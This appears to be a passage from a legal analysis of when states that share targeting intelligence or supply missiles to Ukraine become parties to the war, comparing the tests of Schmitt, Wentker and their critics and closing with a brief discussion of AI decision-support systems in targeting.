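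For Schmitt, whether the United States became a party depends on its intent. If it did not mean to help Ukraine attack the *Moskva* or avoid a specific attack by the ship, sharing the information did not make the United States a party, "even if Ukrainian forces used it for those purposes". If American officials confirmed the ship's location so that Ukraine could hit it, the same message would have made the United States a party.

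This relies heavily on a state's intentions, which outsiders can rarely observe. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle, which Schmitt accepts, that a state's description of its own role does not settle whether it is a party, because a government that controls the evidence of its intentions can say that it wanted only to help Ukraine defend itself. When a country at war asks where an enemy cruiser is, an attack is an obvious possibility. Schmitt does not say whether foreseeing the attack would be enough. Wentker would ask what the supporting state knew and would not require a specific intent.

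A longer pattern of sharing makes intent easier to infer. Coventry cites reports that by February 2023 Ukrainian officials "almost never" fired rockets from their American-made HIMARS launchers without detailed coordinates from US personnel. One confirmed location might be a general exchange of information that Ukraine happened to use in an attack, but it is much harder to say that about coordinates supplied for rocket strikes week after week. If the reports are right, the HIMARS strikes are a stronger case under Schmitt's test than the *Moskva*.

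Kirby's denials would not necessarily defeat that case. He said that Ukraine made its own targeting decisions, but Schmitt's factors do not require a supporting state to take part in those decisions. A state that deliberately sends the coordinates for a strike can meet all four factors even if its partner can still cancel the strike.

Schmitt concluded only that the supporting states had "arguably" become parties if the reports were accurate. He thought the public information was not detailed or reliable enough for a firm answer about any particular case. He also noted that states had not agreed on when support makes the supporter a party, so his test remained a proposal unless they adopted it. Later reporting has slightly eased his concern about the evidence. The lack of agreement is more serious, because even complete records of what the Americans sent would not show that states accept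 his factors as law. Van Steenberghe reads the American denials as an implicit sign that direct involvement matters legally, but a government may also deny it simply to avoid provoking Russia.

Schmitt also thinks that supplying intelligence that Ukraine uses in attacks usually amounts to a use of force, though a lawful one.

### Milanovic and responsibility for a partner's acts

Marko Milanovic, a professor of public international law, wrote about the same reports in EJIL:Talk! on the day Schmitt's post appeared. According to Marchant's *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, Milanovic too distinguished between types of intelligence and accepted that sharing could at some point make a state a party. He also observed that American sharing seemed to have increased significantly after a slow start. Coventry, who cites the post, adds that the US apparently hesitated early on because it feared becoming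 a party.

In *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, Milanovic (2021) had already examined a different legal risk, that sharing intelligence can break international law in two ways. Sometimes a rule forbids the sharing itself, whatever the recipient does with the information. For example, a state might pass on an ally's secrets after promising by treaty not to, or share personal data in breach of someone's right to privacy. Sharing a warship's location raises no privacy problem. Sharing can also be unlawful because it helps the recipient break the law. A state can be complicit in a prisoner's torture if it shares intelligence knowing there is a risk that this will lead to the torture, and the intelligence then helps bring it about.

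A state can be complicit in an unlawful act without becoming a party to the war, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a European government gives Ukraine the address of a suspected collaborator, aware that his captors may torture him, and they do. The government could be responsible for helping with the torture, but it has contributed nothing to a military operation against Russia. Marchant points out that generals and warships such as the *Moskva* are lawful targets, so humanitarian law gives no reason to call the United States complicit in those attacks. The United States could still have become a party by helping with them. Milanovic, Schmitt and Goodman (2025) returned to responsibility for assisting unlawful acts in *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, in connection with US strikes on boats.

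Marchant focuses on cases where the shared intelligence is wrong. Humanitarian law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. That duty falls mainly on Ukraine, even when the United States supplies the coordinates. Marchant draws a comparison with the 1999 bombing of a bridge at Varvarin, where American aircraft killed ten civilians during NATO's campaign over Kosovo. The German air force had put the bridge on a list of possible targets. Germany's constitutional court found no breach by the German forces, because the listing was a "temporary and abstract assessment" rather than a decision to attack.

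By analogy, Marchant thinks that supplying general information about Russian troop movements would not make a state liable for a mistaken Ukrainian strike, but leaves open that it could be liable in some cases. The Varvarin ruling is a poor guide to party status because Germany was taking part in the bombing campaign anyway, and the court considered whether it was responsible for one attack, not whether it had joined the conflict.

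### Konchak's claim that NATO states had already joined

In July 2022 Konchak argued that the United States and many of its allies had already become parties to the war in two ways. In his view, a state becomes a party if its operational, logistical or intelligence help forms part of a specific military operation, or if it gives significant help, including weapons and ammunition, that contributes directly to its partner's overall military effort.

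Konchak's first route is close to Schmitt's test and to Ferraro's examples. He gives the example of intelligence that a belligerent uses immediately to carry out attacks, and notes that the United States was apparently providing detailed, real-time targeting information. He is more confident about the facts than Schmitt is, and he says nothing about intent.

The second route is much broader. Konchak relies on John Bassett Moore, an American judge of the international court between the world wars, who called supplying arms "a participation in the war". He also points out that many scholars thought the United States was already in an armed conflict with Germany before Pearl Harbor because of its supplies to Britain, and that the German government called the United States an enemy belligerent. By the time Konchak wrote, the United States had sent Ukraine about $3.4 billion of military equipment,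 and he expected another $20.4 billion in security assistance.

Greenwood and the ICRC both deny that helping a country's war effort in itself amounts to taking part in its operations. Konchak's main reply to his opponents does not address this point. He argues that states never accepted "non-belligerency", the idea that a state may arm a victim of aggression and stay out of the war. But Greenwood's test and the ICRC's depend on how closely the support is connected to the fighting, not on who the aggressor is, so the result would be the same for a state that armed Russia.

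His evidence from the war in Ukraine is also thin. Besides the French, Polish and Hungarian statements, he cites China, which responded to American warnings about arming Russia partly by saying that it was "not a party to the crisis". This does not show whether China thought that sending arms would make it one. Some state practice also counts against his view. Wentker notes that although Kuwait gave Iraq wide-ranging military assistance during the Iran–Iraq war, the Netherlands did not regard Kuwait as a party because it saw no direct connection to the fighting. Many governments have also openly armed Ukraine while denying that they had joined the war, and their conduct is better evidence of how states understand the rule than Hungary's decision to stay away.

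Konchak may therefore be right about the United States because of the targeting intelligence, even if he is wrong about the billions of dollars in equipment. For an ally that sent only weapons, his conclusion depends entirely on the broader route.

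## Wentker's two criteria and the replies to them

Under Konchak's broader route, any state that gave Ukraine enough aid could become a party. Alexander Wentker, a German international lawyer, looks at what a state contributes to particular military operations, so a supplier does not become a party just by sending more. He set out both of his criteria in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law* (2022), and finished the substantive work in January, a month before the invasion, so he did not design them for Ukraine. He wrote about Ukraine on EJIL:Talk! that March, developed the argument in a 2023 article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* and turned the thesis into a book in 2024.

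In the 2023 article, Wentker argues that a state helping one side in an existing war becomes a party if it meets two criteria:

- Its contribution has a direct connection to harm to the enemy.
- It coordinates with its partner closely enough to have a part in decisions about their operations.

The first criterion depends on the legal idea of hostilities, which covers more than attacks. Someone who scouts a target or plans a raid takes part in hostilities without firing. Most of a country's wider war effort, such as making ammunition, does not count. Wentker suggests treating a connection as direct if the act harms the enemy in one step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. He draws on the ICRC's guidance on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Suppose a Ukrainian crew fires a rocket at a Russian depot after an allied analyst has confirmed what the building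 is. The crew causes the harm, and the analyst, unlike the company that built the rocket, has carried out part of the same operation.

The second criterion separates partners from states that happen to have the same enemy. Two states that attack Russia without coordinating could be fighting two separate wars against it. Partners do not all have to coordinate with one another. If Britain and Poland each planned operations with Ukraine but never with each other, all three could still be parties on the same side. Wentker looks for a role in strategic, operational or tactical decisions because parties bear the main responsibility for fighting lawfully, which assumes that they help decide how to fight. But he also says that partners meet this standard if their contributions effectively build on one another, which is a much easier test to meet than having a say in whether to fire.

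### Knowledge without intent

Under the older law, whether two states were at war could depend on whether they meant to be. Humanitarian law now applies based on the facts, so Wentker requires only that a government know what it is doing, not that it intend to become a party or realise that it has become one. If Ukraine asked an ally for a ship's position, claiming that it wanted to keep its own vessels away, and then sank the ship, the ally would not have knowingly contributed to the attack. Governments rarely announce what they know, so outsiders would usually have to infer it from the pattern of cooperation.

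The contribution also does not have to be enough to start a war by itself. Wentker and colleagues point out that partners often divide the work. For example, one state might find a target and another might bomb it. Wentker and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat such a strike differently from one that a single state carried out alone. During the 2003 Iraq war, the United States considered Kuwait and Qatar its co-belligerents because they let American forces launch attacks from their territory, although neither had used armed force itself. It did not take the same view of Ireland, Italy and Germany, which had allowed only stopovers.

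This evidence is useful, but there is little of it. The American position comes from a government legal opinion on a different question, who counted as a "protected person" in occupied Iraq. Kuwait denied the facts without disputing their legal consequences, which does not amount to agreeing with the Americans about the law.

### Applying the criteria to Ukraine

Neither sending arms nor training Ukrainians to use them meets the first criterion, because only the use of a weapon harms Russia. But Wentker thinks a state could become a party if its military advisers help plan a particular operation, because their work can be directly connected to the harm and give their government a role in the decisions.

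He also finds "a good case" that the reported American targeting support met both criteria. Locating and verifying a target is part of attacking it, and the reports suggested to him that the United States knew how Ukraine was using its intelligence and played a significant part in key decisions. He accepts that outsiders cannot fully establish the facts.

Neither a rocket nor a set of coordinates does harm in one step, because someone must first use it. Wentker can therefore distinguish them only by the second half of his test for directness. Coordinates are already part of an operation against a particular target, whereas a rocket in a warehouse might be used anywhere. This reasoning is harder to apply to a weapon that a state delivers specifically for the next day's raid on a named bridge. Wentker and colleagues exclude the "general supply" of weapons, but the word "general" may mean that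 the exclusion does not cover such a delivery.

The criteria apply to Russia's supporters too. Belarus let Russia launch much of its invasion from Belarusian territory, which could be a direct enough connection. Wentker says Belarus could be a party, depending on how far it coordinated with Russia and what it knew. American cyber operations are harder to assess. The head of US Cyber Command acknowledged "offensive" operations in support of Ukraine but did not explain how they related to Ukraine's own operations.

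### How Schmitt's test differs

Schmitt does not require a state to want to be a party either. His four-factor test includes the intent to help with specific operations, and this is his clearest difference from Wentker.

| | Schmitt | Wentker |
|---|---|---|
| Mental element | Intent to contribute to a specific operation or frustrate one by the enemy | Knowledge of the relevant facts |
| Role in decisions | Not required, though it matters how integral the support is | Some part in decisions about the coordinated operations |
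| Defensive warnings | Can count if the state means to frustrate a specific enemy operation | Can count if they let a partner disrupt a specific enemy targeting operation |

American officials said they neither knew of the planned attack on the *Moskva* nor helped decide on it. If that is true, their help did not make the United States a party under either test. The tests could give different results if the officials had known that Ukraine was about to fire when they confirmed the ship's position, but had wanted only to help Ukraine protect its coast in general. Schmitt would find no intent to help with a specific operation, whereas Wentker would find the necessary knowledge and would consider the United States a party if the two governments had coordinated closely enough.

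Now suppose the officials hoped that Ukraine would sink the ship but left every decision to Kyiv. The United States could meet all of Schmitt's factors. It would not be a party under the stricter version of Wentker's second criterion, but it might be under the looser version, because the Ukrainian attack built on the American reply.

Wentker's test has a practical advantage because a government can disguise what it wanted more easily than what it must have known. But as with Schmitt's test, the case for party status is stronger for the repeated HIMARS strikes than for the sinking of the *Moskva*.

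### Missiles that need the supplier's help

In March 2024, the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* asked in a headline when a country becomes a party to the war, giving Taurus cruise missiles and ground troops as examples. Wentker (2026), in *Publications*, lists the article among his media interviews. Part of the debate over long-range missiles such as the German Taurus was about how far the supplying state would have to help operate them. A year later, in *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Wentker cited such debates as evidence that it can be hard to tell who operates a system.

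If Germany delivered missiles and trained Ukrainian crews, who then chose the targets and programmed the flights themselves, it would only have supplied arms and training. If German officers prepared the target data for each strike, their work would be part of a specific operation, much like the intelligence that Wentker thinks can make a state a party. This would be true even if the officers worked from Germany, because his criteria don't require a supporter to have troops in Ukraine.

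Some cases fall in between. Germany might provide maps of a whole region that the missile needs for navigation, without knowing where Ukraine would aim it. That looks more like providing a general capability than contributing to one attack. If German technicians had to update the data before every launch, their help would be harder to separate from the strikes. A supplier that only lifts a ban on firing its missiles into Russia has made a political decision of some importance, but it has not yet contributed to any particular operation.

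### The Chatham House paper

The 2024 Chatham House paper drew on the research for Wentker's book and on nearly two years of meetings. According to the Lieber Institute's *Joining in Wars* (2024), the participants included legal advisers to governments and international organisations, who attended in a personal capacity. Their involvement makes the criteria more practical but does not mean that their governments accept them.

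Wentker and colleagues loosened the second criterion. They require "some degree of cooperation or coordination" and say nobody can fix the exact degree in the abstract. Joint decision-making still appears in their example of military advisers, but it is no longer the general measure. This brings the framework closer to Schmitt's and makes it harder for a supporting state to avoid party status by leaving the final decision to its partner.

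For the first criterion, they treat the nature and scale of the support, and how close it is in place and time to the harm, as helpful but not decisive. They adopt Ferraro's examples of support that makes a state a party (transporting troops to the front line and refuelling during air operations), but carrying equipment between bases does not make it one.

The paper also specifies that routine intelligence sharing under a standing agreement is not enough to make a state a party to the war. Real-time delivery helps to show a direct connection but is neither necessary nor sufficient, so Germany could not establish that it had stayed out of the war just by pointing to the reported delay in its targeting intelligence.

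A state stops being a party when its support no longer meets the criteria, for example if it stops carrying out airstrikes and only delivers aircraft. Wentker and colleagues want evidence of a lasting change, because otherwise a state could move in and out of the war from week to week. If American targeting support had made the United States a party, the brief suspension of intelligence sharing in 2025 would probably not have ended that status.

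Unlike the 2023 article, the paper does not try to say whether any particular state has become a party.

### Orakhelashvili's objections

Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, thinks Wentker's paper creates a category the law does not need. A state is either fighting or it is not, he argues, and calling some supporters "co-parties" risks treating accomplices as belligerents. An ally that helps with an unlawful attack may be responsible for its help, but the attack is still the act of the state that decides on it and carries it out. In his view, this is true however close the help comes to the battlefield.

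On this view, the United States would clearly not become a party by giving Ukraine intelligence, however precise the coordinates, as long as Ukraine decided independently what to do with it. The answer on missiles would be less clear, because German officers who programmed every flight might leave Ukraine with little to decide.

Orakhelashvili also insists that a state must use force before it can become a party, and that *jus ad bellum* determines when it has done so. In his view, a Western state could lawfully join Ukraine only through collective self-defence, after a public request from Kyiv. It cannot join "by implication, stealth or through the backdoor". He says that Kuwait and Qatar may have been co-aggressors in 2003 by making their territory available, but that this alone did not necessarily make them parties.

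Wentker and colleagues had considered linking party status to the use of force, but they found no sign that states do so in practice. They also doubted that it would help, because the law on when assistance counts as force is at least as unsettled as the law on party status. At most, they thought, such a link might show that a separate armed conflict had begun. Orakhelashvili's argument is weaker on the requirement of a public request, because that requirement concerns whether a state may lawfully fight for Ukraine. A government that secretly sent pilots to bomb Russian forces would be fighting whether or not Kyiv had made a proper request.

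Orakhelashvili's own threshold is very high. He requires an actual military confrontation between the two states' forces and doubts that a first resort to force is enough. If Poland fired a missile at a Russian base and Russia did not respond, the ICRC would see an armed conflict, but Orakhelashvili apparently would not. On his view, it would then be hard to explain why humanitarian law should govern the Polish crew's choice of target.

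His complaint about vagueness is more persuasive. The paper relies on phrases such as "some degree", and its requirement that the relationship between co-parties warrant treating them as parties to the same conflict is close to circular. A supporter reading the paper could be fairly sure whether a shipment of rifles or a joint airstrike would make it a party, but much less sure about the missile maps. He also objects to deriving criteria from what the law supposedly "presupposes" when neither treaties nor custom state them.

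### The 2025 exchange

EJIL:Talk! published a discussion of Wentker's book between 1 and 3 April 2025, in which two of the reviewers questioned where his criteria come from. By Wentker's account, Milanovic observed that identifying parties involves implicit value judgments about how close a state's conduct must be to military harm. Wentker largely agreed. When he began his research, he had hoped that general theories of causation would help him draw the line, but they did not. He replies that the judgments come from existing law, through concepts such as hostilities, though he concedes that the resulting line is approximate. His reply answers the charge that he invented the standard, but leaves much of Orakhelashvili's complaint about vagueness unanswered.

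Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former government lawyer, questioned Wentker's reading of state practice. States that joined the coalition against Islamic State applied humanitarian law from their first strikes. Wentker had taken this as a sign that they saw themselves as joining an existing conflict, since a single strike on an armed group would not normally start one. Deeks suggested that some states may instead think humanitarian law applies to any military strike in self-defence, and pointed to an American statement about the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

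Wentker replied that the Soleimani strike was between states, where one strike can be enough, so it reveals little about wars with armed groups. He still prefers his own explanation, but calls the coalition's statements only "an implicit indicator" and accepts that practice is weak evidence when states give no reasons. The same caution should apply to the American denials about targeting intelligence, which Wentker and Van Steenberghe had both read as a hint about the law.

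Milanovic also doubted how much party status should matter to policy, since a legal threshold and a sensible political limit may differ. Wentker accepts this point. For instance, a government that fears Russia's reaction might refuse to send a missile even if sending it would not make that government's state a party to the war.

That reaction worried Paul Berman, the British government lawyer who called the lower threshold for joining an existing war a salutary reminder. He found the criteria a helpful starting point, though governments would not necessarily endorse all of them. In his EJIL: Talk! post, he warned that a state's own analysis may be of limited value if its adversary reads the situation differently and acts accordingly. Wentker answers that governments could reduce this risk by publishing their criteria. That would help if Moscow misunderstood the Western criteria, but it would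 help less if Moscow agreed with them and believed that American officers were choosing targets, because the evidence against this is mostly secret.

Berman also doubted whether being a co-party adds to a state's obligations. Wentker replies that he never claimed it did. In his view, a co-party has the same duties as any other party, and his argument is about what those duties require of it when its partners are fighting too.

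Philippa Webb, another reviewer, asked what happens when artificial intelligence helps choose targets. Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends actions to commanders. She worried that these systems may in practice replace human judgment and leave states less aware of how their partners, or even their own forces, reach decisions.

Wentker thinks that his criteria can cover this. If a supporting state runs the system and passes the resulting target data to Ukraine for a specific operation, its position is the same as if it had shared conventional targeting intelligence. If the state instead hands over the system and Ukraine generates the data itself, the state has supplied a military tool, and its help is not directly connected to hostilities. A state also remains responsible for what its armed forces do with such a system, even if no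 human has time to intervene.

Knowledge is the harder problem, because Wentker's framework requires a supporter to know what it is contributing to. He suggests that if software makes the individual recommendations, lawyers may have to give more weight to the earlier decision to deploy it. He leaves open how far that decision can settle the question of knowledge.
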